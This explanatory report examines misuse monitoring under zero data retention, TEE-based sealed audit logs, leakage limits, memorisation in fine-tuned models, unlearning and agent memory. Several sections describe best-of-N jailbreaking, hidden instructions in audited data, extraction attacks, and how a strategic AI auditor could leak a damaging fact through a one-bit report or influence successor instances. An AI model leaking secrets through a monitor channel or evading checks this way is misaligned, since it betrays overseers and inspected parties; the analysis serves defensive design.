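An inspector looking for forbidden uses of an approved model may have to read all of one customer's requests together. Companies that sell access to AI models have the same problem, and many of their customers insist that the companies keep no data. Under zero data retention, a monitoring program can check each request while the model handles it, but it can't compare today's request with yesterday's.

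### Harm that no single request reveals

Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many honest engineers ask each of these questions.

A monitor loses a lot of evidence if it reads each of a customer's questions separately. Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that an attacker is five times as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of question. A provider that blocked everyone who asked one such question would block about 2,000 innocent customers for each attacker. But if one customer asks six different questions of this kind, and each is independent evidence, the chance that this customer is an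 attacker rises to about 61%.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If each had a 1% chance, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 200 succeeded. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that requests made with a company's stolen access key look ordinary one at a time, which makes the thief hard to spot too.

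CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some memory over time. The companies disagree mainly about who should hold that memory.

### What the laboratories' terms allow in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models. These are the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use, and the Fable models, which are on general sale with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems check the retained text. A small group of approved staff can read a conversation if, for example, those systems flag it, and Anthropic records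 every such access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had predicted the policy would be unpopular. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not use the models, and that the policy led Microsoft to restrict them internally.

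Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* set out a replacement in September. The customer can store the text in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and automated systems search a rolling window of it for signs of misuse. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the start of a public beta in November. Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal work until they can switch to the new system.

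The new system still requires 30 days of storage, according to Metz. Anthropic's software scans the stored text in occasional 15-minute sessions. If it finds something, the customer gets the details and Anthropic gets an alert without the text. In September, Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had neither disclosed the length of the monitoring window nor argued that detection needs exactly 30 days. An attacker who spaced his six questions further apart than the window would be much harder to catch.

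OpenAI took a different position in August. It would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models and add a system that its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls Private Safety Processing. This system also looks for patterns across requests, using text that the customer stores. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity, unless the customer chooses to share more for an appeal.

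When OpenAI withdraws zero data retention from a customer for a particular model, it can keep that customer's text in encrypted logs, which no person may review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the text its classifiers flag and have staff read it. Even under zero data retention, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that people can review them.

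| Arrangement | Where the text goes | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero data retention | The provider keeps no copy after processing | Nothing, apart from the exception for images |
| Anthropic's standard terms for Mythos and Fable | Storage for at least 30 days, outside the customer's control | Some conversations, for example those that automated systems flag |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer can keep it in its own cloud account for 30 days | An alert without the text |
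| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI's exception for severe risks | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | The flagged text |

Several of these arrangements are zero retention only for the provider, since the customer's account still holds the conversations. That works well against a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen key, because the customer also wants to catch them. It works less well if the customer is the culprit, because the customer would receive the details of the alert and hold the evidence. The provider could still cut off access, but it would have to decide based only on the alert's category and severity.

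The terms also matter to anyone building an AI auditor. If a regulator ran the monthly audit on a Fable model under the standard terms, Anthropic would store the inspected laboratory's compute records for at least 30 days, and the laboratory might well be a competitor of Anthropic's. Customer-controlled storage would move the records to the regulator's own account, but the laboratory may object to that just as much. The parties would probably have to use an older model with zero data retention, or run an open model on a machine they both accept.

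### When the law requires a record

A provider can also lose the right to delete its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and news publishers later argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete.

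The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and in October the judge approved ending the order. The logs OpenAI had already saved remained available for the lawsuit, and the company had to keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

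For more than four months, the affected customers could not rely on OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion. If an AI auditor kept ordinary logs, a lawsuit unrelated to the laboratory it inspected could similarly delay their deletion.

The EU AI Act gives authorities a duty to delete data and companies a duty to keep logs. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Once the duties in Articles 19 and 26 apply, companies that supply or use such systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

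Together, these articles point towards an arrangement in which the company keeps the record and the authority deletes its copy, much like the hash-committed archives proposed for audits between states. Article 78 also allows the authority some retention. A regulator checking whether a training run continued from March into April still needs the March figure in April, and could explain this when it first requests the figure. It would have more trouble justifying a permanent archive for questions nobody has thought of yet.

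The Act requires high-risk systems to log events, which need not include the full text of every conversation. Its list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring and credit scoring, but probably not auditing compute records.

### A log that only the box can open

Auditor-in-a-box, a design from 2026, lets a party keep a record without being able to read it. An open model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and answers only questions that both sides have approved. For deployed AI services, the provider keeps its customers' conversations but cannot open them.

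The designers were worried about the scope of monitoring as well as storage. A monitoring program looks for whatever its instructions describe, so the same program could search for biological weapons or for political opinions, and the customer normally can't see which. The design makes those instructions part of an agreement:

1. The provider and the customer sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the steps of the calculation and the permitted output. Each step is either a short program, which both sides sign word for word, or a call to a named open model with written rules.
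2. The TEE creates two keys. Anyone can encrypt a log with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that key never leaves the TEE in readable form. The hardware ties it to the approved software on one particular chip.
3. As conversations take place, the provider encrypts each log and stores only the encrypted version.
4. When the provider wants to look for misuse, it sends the encrypted logs and a question to the TEE, which rejects any question outside the plan.
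5. If the question is allowed, the TEE decrypts the logs and the model answers. An ordinary program then releases only the permitted output.

In the designers' demonstration, a user uploads her own chat messages, and a laboratory may ask only what percentage of them concern work. The trusted execution environment (TEE) checks the question against the agreed rules, sorts the conversations and releases totals that contain no personal details and cover groups of at least three.

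This would let a monitor see all six of the attacker's questions together. But from a single "yes" covering a million accounts, the provider would not know whom to stop, and naming one account out of a million takes about 20 bits. If the provider instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each account, up to a million bits could leave the TEE. The one-bit limit applies to each run, so the plan also has to limit the number of runs.

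The customer still has to trust the provider not to keep a copy of the conversation before encrypting the log, because the provider has the readable text while its model is answering. OpenAI is testing private inference, a possible remedy that, according to Metz, would hide prompts and answers from the company even during processing.

If the private key is tied to one chip and one version of the software, a broken chip or a security fix could make the old logs unreadable unless the parties have a safe way to move the key. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* includes software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for such systems. On the other hand, destroying the key would make every log unreadable at once, which is much easier than finding and erasing each copy.

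Sealed logs can still be exposed, as the designers acknowledge. A thief who broke the TEE's protection could read everything in the archive. A court could order the provider to preserve the encrypted files, and might then press both parties to sign a plan that opened them. Zero data retention avoids these risks unless a court orders the provider to start keeping logs.

### Appeals and a public ledger

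The model inside the TEE will sometimes flag innocent activity. The accused party then has a fixed time to clear itself. It can correct a small error in the data that caused the flag, such as a typing mistake, and have the TEE rerun the question. It can also propose a second question, for example to show that an apparent public figure's name is an internal product name. Both kinds of appeal run inside the TEE under signed instructions, which should stop either side from using an appeal to extract data or widen the search.

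The designers argue that a wrongly flagged party will always have evidence that clears it, and a guilty one won't. This seems too optimistic. A laboratory that truthfully described a job as an evaluation may have no document to prove it, particularly if the engineer who ran the job has left, and a guilty laboratory might be able to fabricate one.

The designers also think appeals make it safe to use a more sensitive filter, because honest parties can correct its mistakes. Appeals could still create a lot of work. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million accounts each month, a thousand innocent customers would have to defend themselves.

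A dishonest party could keep appealing with small changes until something passed. To expose this, the TEE writes to a public ledger that allows new entries but no deletions. The ledger shows each plan, signature, submission, verdict and appeal, including failed appeals, but none of the underlying data. A long series of rejections would suggest cheating, since an honest party should need only an occasional correction.

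The ledger keeps a record for people that the model doesn't retain, but it can also leak information. For each successful appeal, a model inside the TEE writes a summary of a few words, such as "corrected a misspelled name." Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 can carry about 50 bits, nearly as much as a year of weekly yes-or-no answers. Having the model choose from a fixed list of eight reasons would reduce that to three bits.

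The defence against hidden instructions in the data has a similar problem, because a cheating party can test such instructions on its own copy of the open model. The designers suggest that each side put its own secret filter in front of the model, so that the other side cannot practise against it. The filter could read the data but not change it, and could return only a tiny amount of information. Even so, it would be an unaudited program reading the other side's secrets, and the parties would have to count each of its alarms as part of the output.

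### A human auditor who returns

A signed plan, like a cryptographic commitment, covers only the data that the laboratory chooses to submit. The designers therefore add a human auditor, perhaps from an organisation such as METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. She would work inside the laboratory for a while, with access to its data and part of its code, to find out which questions are worth asking. She would turn each question into an automatic check, such as whether the laboratory had trained on certain personal data, and the TEE could then report one bit a week. She would return periodically to confirm that the checks were still connected to the laboratory's real systems and to look for new questions.

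The laboratory therefore still has to reveal secrets to a person who will remember them, but she doesn't have to read everything all the time, and the weekly checks continue while she is away. A laboratory that knew the date of her next visit could disconnect the checks and restore them just before she arrived, so at least some visits should be unannounced.

Letting the TEE query the data centre directly would also help, because a laboratory that selects the files for its own audit can easily tamper with them. But direct access would bring many more secrets into the TEE than the audit needs.

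### The prototype

The designers have released open-source code that runs example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, on hardware that anyone can rent. They acknowledge that user data in the demonstration is not secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see what each has submitted. They also say that plans and data may disappear if the TEE restarts, and that the interface isn't ready for real users and would be difficult for two people to use without help.

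They have only begun to explore how two parties would agree on a plan. A small change in a prompt can alter a model's answers, so each side needs to know how the instructions will work on data it cannot see. No one with a real interest in breaking the system has tried to do so. The prototype shows that the components work together, but it provides little evidence that they would protect valuable secrets.

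### When one bit is the secret

A limit on the model's answers is easier to rely on than the model's good behaviour. If an ordinary program releases only one "yes" or "no" each week, copying out a one-megabyte file through those answers would take about 154,000 years.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit harm. He begins with a problem that Butler Lampson, a computer scientist, described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program, which produces a bill and sends a copy to the program's owner. The owner should learn only what the customer owes, but the amount billed could also depend on the confidential data. Lampson advised removing such hidden channels where possible and otherwise reducing how much information they can carry.

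That advice works well if the leak is accidental, because one random bit from a bank's customer file is useless to almost anyone. But a strategic program, one that can reason about the effects of what it sends, could use a single bit to reveal whether a particular person is likely to default on a loan. If the program and the recipient both identify that as the most damaging fact in the file, the program doesn't need to send anything more to explain what the bit refers to.

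One could object that this is only efficient compression, which Lampson's approach already allows. Schroeder de Witt replies that the danger comes from choosing which fact to keep based on the damage it will do.

A laboratory's compute records contain several facts of this kind, such as whether its next model will be much larger than the last.

### Applying the argument to a weekly report

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on information does support a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

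- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and the recipient do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The channel can carry less information than the most harmful fact contains.

Suppose the auditor-in-a-box reports once a week whether the laboratory complied. If an ordinary program calculates the answer by adding chip-hours, it does not choose its answers strategically, and the limit of one answer a week protects the laboratory. If a language model must judge whether an "evaluation" was really training, the answer depends on a system whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. Putting an ordinary program after the model doesn't solve this, because the program only passes on the model's judgement.

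Shared knowledge between the model and whoever reads its reports is also hard to rule out. An official who reads the report probably has no private understanding with the model, but a government could have tampered with the model or could use another AI system to interpret the reports. Two copies of the same open model share everything they learned in training, even if the operator deletes every context. Inspectors might try to detect a private understanding by posing as the recipient, but Schroeder de Witt expects this test to fail once AI agents can authenticate their messages.

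The parties could use five models from developers in different countries and accept only an answer that at least three of them support. A dishonest message would then get through only if several models supported it. This would help most if the models had little training in common.

Comparing the size of the channel with the size of the secret requires a measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

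H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A yes-or-no fact contains one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits if one answer has a probability of 1%. A weekly yes-or-no report can carry one bit, so a single report can always reveal such a fact. If the secret is which of eight equally likely designs the laboratory has chosen, it contains three bits, and one report could halve the list but not reveal the choice completely. Deleting the model's context makes it harder to spread the rest over later reports, because the next instance has no record of what the last one sent. A damaging yes-or-no fact can be leaked in one report, so leaking it requires no coordination between instances.

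Making the report less reliable doesn't help much. Suppose the TEE reversed its answer at random 10% of the time. The channel's capacity would fall from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits per report, but a recipient who started with even odds on the secret fact would still be 90% sure after one report. If the fact stayed the same and the model signalled it in three weekly reports, the majority answer would be right 97% of the time. An honest laboratory would also get about five false accusations a year. It could appeal, but an appeal wouldn't remove information the recipient already has.

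A weekly report therefore gives strong protection to secrets that do harm only in bulk, such as a model's weights or a large body of code, but weak protection to short facts. Schroeder de Witt's argument concerns the worst case, and he reports no experiment in which a model leaked information this way. A model whose goals ruled out harming the laboratory would not misuse the channel, but the laboratory would need a reason to believe the model had such goals.

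Inspectors can use more capable AI to improve monitoring, but Schroeder de Witt thinks that greater capability helps the two sides unequally. It helps inspectors find and narrow channels, while helping a dishonest agent choose what to send through those that remain. He offers no measurements, so it is hard to know how large the agent's advantage would be.

More simply, the laboratory can list the short facts that would hurt it most and keep them out of the TEE where the audit doesn't need them. An auditor that never receives the release schedule can't reveal the release date. Article 78 helps for the same reason, since it allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data. But some of the damaging facts are part of the evidence. To check the limit of 100 units, the auditor has to know how much computing power the laboratory is using on its next model.

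## Training on classified data: what cannot be deleted from a model's weights

The audits described so far all leave the model's weights unchanged, so the operator can delete what the auditor has read. An auditor trained on past inspections would probably be better at its job, but nobody could then remove one laboratory's secrets from it. The US military has reportedly considered training models on its own secrets.

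### Models on classified networks

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, runs commercial AI models on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight suppliers that will work on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

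The announcement doesn't mention how long anyone may keep prompts and answers, or whether anyone may train on them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one deal in more detail. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. The contract language it published doesn't cover retention or training either.

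The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, obtained through a lawsuit. They cover the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military uses, and it hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis. That phrase could mean further training, or it could mean that the companies use feedback to improve their next product.

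The clearest evidence of a plan to train models on classified data comes from an unnamed US defence official cited by MIT Technology Review. According to *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, The Decoder's summary of that report, the department was discussing military versions of commercial models. Companies would train a copy of a model in an accredited data centre, and the department would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, with clearance. The department would first try the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

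Only one source reports this plan, and none of the official documents above confirms it. In documented practice, models read classified material and answer questions about it. Many customers want to keep it that way. Fortune (2026) describes companies that help the government use language models on confidential data without exposing it through training. The founder of one of these companies estimated the market at about $2 billion.

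### Why one example cannot be subtracted

An operator can erase a context as a unit because the records sit in it as text, separate from everything else. Training doesn't store records in this way. For each example, the training program measures the model's error and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η∇*L*(*w*ₜ; *x*ₜ).

Here *w*ₜ stands for the weights before the step, *x*ₜ for the example, *L* for the error and η for a factor that scales the step. ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error grows fastest. The size and direction of each step depend on the current weights, and therefore on every earlier example.

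In a toy model with a single weight that starts at 0, each training example moves the weight halfway towards a target. Example A has a target of 10, so the weight moves to 5. Example B has a target of 2, so the weight then moves to 3.5. If the owner of example A wants it removed, subtracting A's step of 5 leaves −1.5, but a model trained only on B would have ended at 1. The subtraction fails because B's step depended on where A had left the weight. A large model has billions of weights, and fine-tuning may involve thousands of steps.

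The operator can still remove everything the model learned from the classified data at once by going back to a copy of the original weights. This is especially easy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Deleting every copy of the adapter removes everything the model learned in that training.

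Removing one laboratory's records while keeping the benefit of the others is much harder. The reliable method is to retrain the model without that laboratory's records, which requires the operator to have kept the records of all the others. A regulator that wanted the option of removing any one inspection from the model would therefore have to store the records of nearly all of them.

### How much fine-tuned models reproduce

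Researchers usually test memorisation by prompting a model with the text just before a passage in its training data. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses a standard definition, which counts a passage as memorised if the model then reproduces it exactly while always choosing the most probable next token. The memorisation rate is the number of such passages divided by the number of training samples.

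*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) applied this kind of test to emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal messages became public. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models with LoRA on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 others that contained phone numbers. Half of the emails with phone numbers appeared once in the training data, and the rest appeared two to five times.

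| Phone numbers recovered from | Email seen once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The models may have been trained on some of these emails before fine-tuning, since the collection has been public for years. But the rise with repetition suggests that fine-tuning caused much of the memorization. The models' confidence also helped to separate real numbers from invented ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model was more confident in the correct one about 91% of the time.

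This makes it risky to train an auditor on compliance forms, because an outsider who knows the form's standard wording already has most of the text that comes before the secret figure. That figure, a compute total, is also shorter than a phone number.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) is more reassuring, concluding that models fine-tuned with LoRA are highly resistant to extraction. The results probably differ because the attackers started with different information. The study's setup was similar to earlier work in which the attacker starts with an almost empty prompt and collects whatever the model writes, while the attacker in the Enron test had the rest of the email. A model may therefore reveal very little to a stranger but a great deal to someone who has half of a leaked document.

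The evidence from hospital records is more mixed. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write a follow-up plan for each patient. Patients' names appeared in the input records but not in the target plans, so the task did not require the models to learn names.

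The researchers then prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a name, and in a stricter test for leaks they added the name's first letter. With the letter, the smallest Llama model produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, although both totals covered only 15 different names. Without the letter, it produced one correct name before and one after. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's total fell from 83 correct names to 48.

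The untrained models had never seen these private records, so their correct answers must have been guesses, made easier because many Germans share the same names. A count of leaked names therefore means little without the same count from a model that never saw the data. A secret like a random access code would not have this problem, because a model would not guess one by chance.

Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. This result and the Enron result may seem to conflict because the Enron researchers repeated whole emails, whereas a common name in a hospital turns up in many different sentences. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more than frequency.

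Larger models memorise more of their original training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* tested passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract, and recovered about 20% of them from a model with 125 million parameters and 71% from one with 6 billion. Szep and colleagues did not find that fine-tuning consistently made models of 8 to 12 billion parameters leak more names. The models on classified networks are presumably far larger than any of these, so the exact rates don't apply to them. Even so, leaking a third to a half of the phone numbers that appeared only once is far too much for a laboratory with secrets to protect.

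### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of particular training data without retraining the model from the start. Ideally, it would produce the model that would have existed without that data. In the one-weight example, this means getting from 3.5 to 1. Most practical methods instead train the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answer.

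Szep and colleagues tested two methods of this kind. UnDial lowers the probability that the model assigns to the tokens it should forget. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of texts to prefer the one with the names masked. Both usually reduced leaks with a modest loss in the model's performance, and both were easier to run than methods that act during fine-tuning.

However, the researchers applied UnDial to one set of names and tested the model on another. If untargeted names also became harder to extract, the model had probably learned to avoid completing names in general. That is useful for a hospital, but it looks more like suppressing the names than removing them from the weights. Direct preference optimisation is even closer to suppression, because its training included a prompt telling the model to withhold all personal details.

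Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce training text that it does not normally reveal. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service. The altered model reproduced pieces of New York Times articles that it had memorised during earlier training. Chatbots don't tend to reveal such passages under ordinary tests, because their developers have trained them to behave like assistants, but the articles were still in the model's weights.

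Training on other material doesn't reliably overwrite old data either. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that after further fine-tuning, Meditron, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, still reproduced about 70% of the passages it had memorised from clinical guidelines and research abstracts. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that data memorised during fine-tuning often survives later training on human preferences. It also found little sign that models memorise the data used in that later stage, so how much a model memorises may depend heavily on the training method.

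A regulator could test whether an AI auditor has unlearned a secret by fine-tuning it on related public material, doing the same to a model that never saw the secret, and checking whether the secret comes back only in the auditor. This is a better test than asking the auditor for the secret, since getting no answer doesn't prove that the secret is gone from its weights. But even this test covers only the kinds of training the regulator tries.

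How much this matters depends on who can reach the model. An outsider who sees only one of the four permitted codes each month can't extract a document from the weights, but someone who steals the weights can query and retrain them for years. Fine-tuning also moves the secret from a context that the operator wipes every month into weights that engineers tend to back up and copy to several machines.

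### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits in advance how much a model can learn from any one record. A training method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record can't make any outcome much more likely. ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ (delta) allows some extra probability beyond that limit, and engineers normally make it tiny. To meet the definition, the training program caps each example's influence on every step and adds random noise.

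Suppose an intelligence service wants to know where a particular engineer works. From a model trained without her record, it would guess correctly 1% of the time, because it knows the country's main weapons sites. If the operator instead includes her record, with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001, the chance of a correct guess is at most

e² × 0.01 + 0.00001 ≈ 7.39 × 0.01 + 0.00001 ≈ 7.4%.

At ε = 8, the multiplier is about 2,981 and the limit is above 100%, so the definition provides no guarantee about this guess. It would still protect something much harder to guess. If the chance of guessing correctly without her record were one in a million, the limit would be about 0.3%. Szep and colleagues used values of ε between 2 and 8.

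The guarantee is also much weaker when the same secret appears in several records, because each additional record multiplies the limit by e^ε. If two documents name the engineer's workplace, the limit at ε = 2 rises from 7.4% to about 55%. With three documents, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it is no longer useful.

Hospitals can often work within these terms, because they want a model to learn what thousands of patients have in common, and no single patient's record affects that much. But a weapons programme's most valuable secret may be something its documents have in common, such as a design feature that hundreds of reports mention. Differential privacy does little to hide that feature, because the model would learn it even if any one report were left out.

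A regulator could treat all of each laboratory's documents as one record. But if it inspects only a dozen laboratories, the noise has to hide a twelfth of the data, so the model would probably learn very little.

In the hospital experiment, differential privacy reduced one measure of leaked names by more than 60%, more than any other method did, and it didn't require a list of the names to protect. But training was unstable, results varied from run to run, and the models sometimes repeated themselves. Adding direct preference optimisation afterwards produced a model that leaked no names when it always chose its most probable answer, but leaked more than direct preference optimisation alone when the researchers collected 32 varied answers to each prompt.

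### What the auditor loses without training

Fine-tuning improved the models' follow-up plans for hospital patients. Szep and colleagues scored each plan by how closely its meaning matched the real one, with 1 as roughly a perfect match. The smallest Llama model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.71 after fine-tuning. A Gemma model with twelve times as many parameters scored 0.52 without fine-tuning, so its larger size did not make up for the missing training.

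Some of that improvement may come from matching the doctors' style. A model trained on thousands of plans from one hospital learns how its doctors phrase things, and a good prompt with a few examples might have achieved part of the same effect. An auditor needs to learn something harder, such as which patterns of chip use suggest that an "evaluation" is really training. If an inspector caught a laboratory disguising training in a new way, a model trained on that case might recognise the trick elsewhere, while a model that never learns from inspections would need someone to describe it.

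A model trained on past classification decisions would also tend to repeat the mistakes in them, and do so faster. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports on a memo of 5 October 2026 that orders a trial of AI tools for deciding which documents should be secret. The Air Force, which developed the tools, says the existing manual process, which has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, has high error rates and often classifies too much.

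Training on past audits would also reopen a channel between instances. Suppose the March auditor clears a doubtful job and the operator adds its reasoning to the training data. The April auditor then starts with a slight tendency to clear similar jobs, even though it has never seen the March context. The March instance could also use its written reasoning to influence its successors deliberately. A laboratory could use the same channel by filling its records with hundreds of harmless jobs described in the words it plans to use later for a forbidden one.

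A ban on fine-tuning with inspected data therefore protects against both accumulating secrets and pursuing plans across tasks. The operator can reduce the risk of such plans by training only on verdicts that people have checked, but this does not reduce the risk of accumulating secrets.

### Other ways to supply experience

The simplest alternative is to keep past cases in an archive and let the auditor search it. The relevant documents enter the auditor's context for one task, and the operator clears the context afterwards. With an archive, unlike a set of weights, the operator can set different permissions for each document and record which ones the auditor opened. If a laboratory leaves the agreement, the operator can delete its files and the matching entries in the search index.

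An archive also works with any model. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work away from Anthropic's models by September, after a dispute over limits on military use. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said it had been a mistake to rely on one model in an industry where the leader changes every month. If the Pentagon had trained Anthropic's models on years of intelligence reports, it would have had to repeat that training on a competitor's model and make sure every old copy was deleted.

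But being able to search an archive doesn't give an auditor the skill to recognise a suspicious pattern, and without that skill it won't search for the case that explains the pattern. The archive also gathers secrets in one place, and AI systems can disclose what they retrieve from such stores. The parties would at least have to keep one laboratory's documents out of another's audit.

Synthetic cases could teach some of the missing skill. Experts could invent a laboratory, write a year of compute records for it and hide a forbidden training run in them. Because the records are fictional, real laboratories could read the entire training set before agreeing to its use. The experts would also know the right answer to every case, which is often unclear in a real inspection.

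Invented records may not resemble real ones closely enough. In experiments by Szep and colleagues, fine-tuning on synthetic financial documents increased leaks of every type of personal detail, while fine-tuning on real hospital records sometimes made a model less likely to reproduce dates and postcodes. An auditor that did well on invented laboratories would therefore still need testing on real ones. A secret could also end up in the training set under another name if the people writing the invented records base a case on a real evasion, or have an AI system write it after reading real records.

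A third possibility is to train a separate adapter for each site or clearance level. If every user of a model already has permission to read everything in its training data, extracting that data reveals nothing they could not already read. The reported Pentagon plan partly follows this idea, since the companies would train a separate copy inside an accredited data centre. But clearance alone is a rough guide to what someone may read. A person with secret clearance may normally read only the secret documents that her work requires, while a model trained on all of them could answer questions about any of them. To enforce that limit, the department would need many small models, each trained on less data.

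In the monthly audit, each laboratory could store its own adapter and give the regulator a hash, as with the March records. The auditor would load the adapter for one task, and the laboratory could destroy it if the agreement ended. This would keep each laboratory's secrets from its competitors. But twelve audits a year provide very few verdicts to learn from, and most of the text would come from the laboratory under inspection. With audits this infrequent, the regulator would probably do better to train the auditor's general skill on synthetic cases and keep the facts about each site in a small archive.

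## Agents with persistent memory: what they gain and what they disclose

An AI system with persistent memory chooses what to write down in one task and read in a later one, whereas people choose which past cases to keep in an archive. Popular assistants already have such memory. Researchers have measured how much memory helps AI systems and how much private information it leads them to reveal. Most of this research covers settings such as office work, shopping and programming, so the results apply only indirectly to audits.

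### How an assistant remembers

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) divides an agent's memory into a store that lasts between sessions, a write step that turns part of the current context into an entry, and a retrieval step that picks entries for a new request. Suppose an AI auditor with persistent memory reads in March that a laboratory trained Model K for 60 units. The write step might save "Model K: 60 units in March". In April, when a new instance reads a record that mentions Model K, the system retrieves the entry and adds it to the context beside the April records. Because the entry is stored outside the weights, the operator can delete it later.

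Some systems save whole conversations, and others save summaries or short facts. Retrieval software may pass only a few entries to the model. According to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), models that can read very long contexts have popularized the simpler method of putting all the memories before the user's prompt. Agents such as OpenClaw, which work directly on a user's computer, read and write their memories as ordinary text files.

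The assistant usually decides what to save. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, cite a study in which users had not asked for 96% of the entries in ChatGPT's memory. They also tested free accounts on five assistants. Two fictional users each mentioned about 83 personal details in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything. After the researchers deleted the chat histories but left the memories, ChatGPT still held 81% of the details and Claude held 31%. ChatGPT's memory page, where users can see what it has saved, showed only 40%.

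### Information in the wrong setting

Whether an assistant should repeat a saved fact depends on who will receive it and why. In her theory of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should flow only in ways that the norms of its original setting allow. A patient's diagnosis may properly pass from her doctor to a specialist but not to her landlord. The theory therefore applies to each flow of information rather than classifying facts as secret or public.

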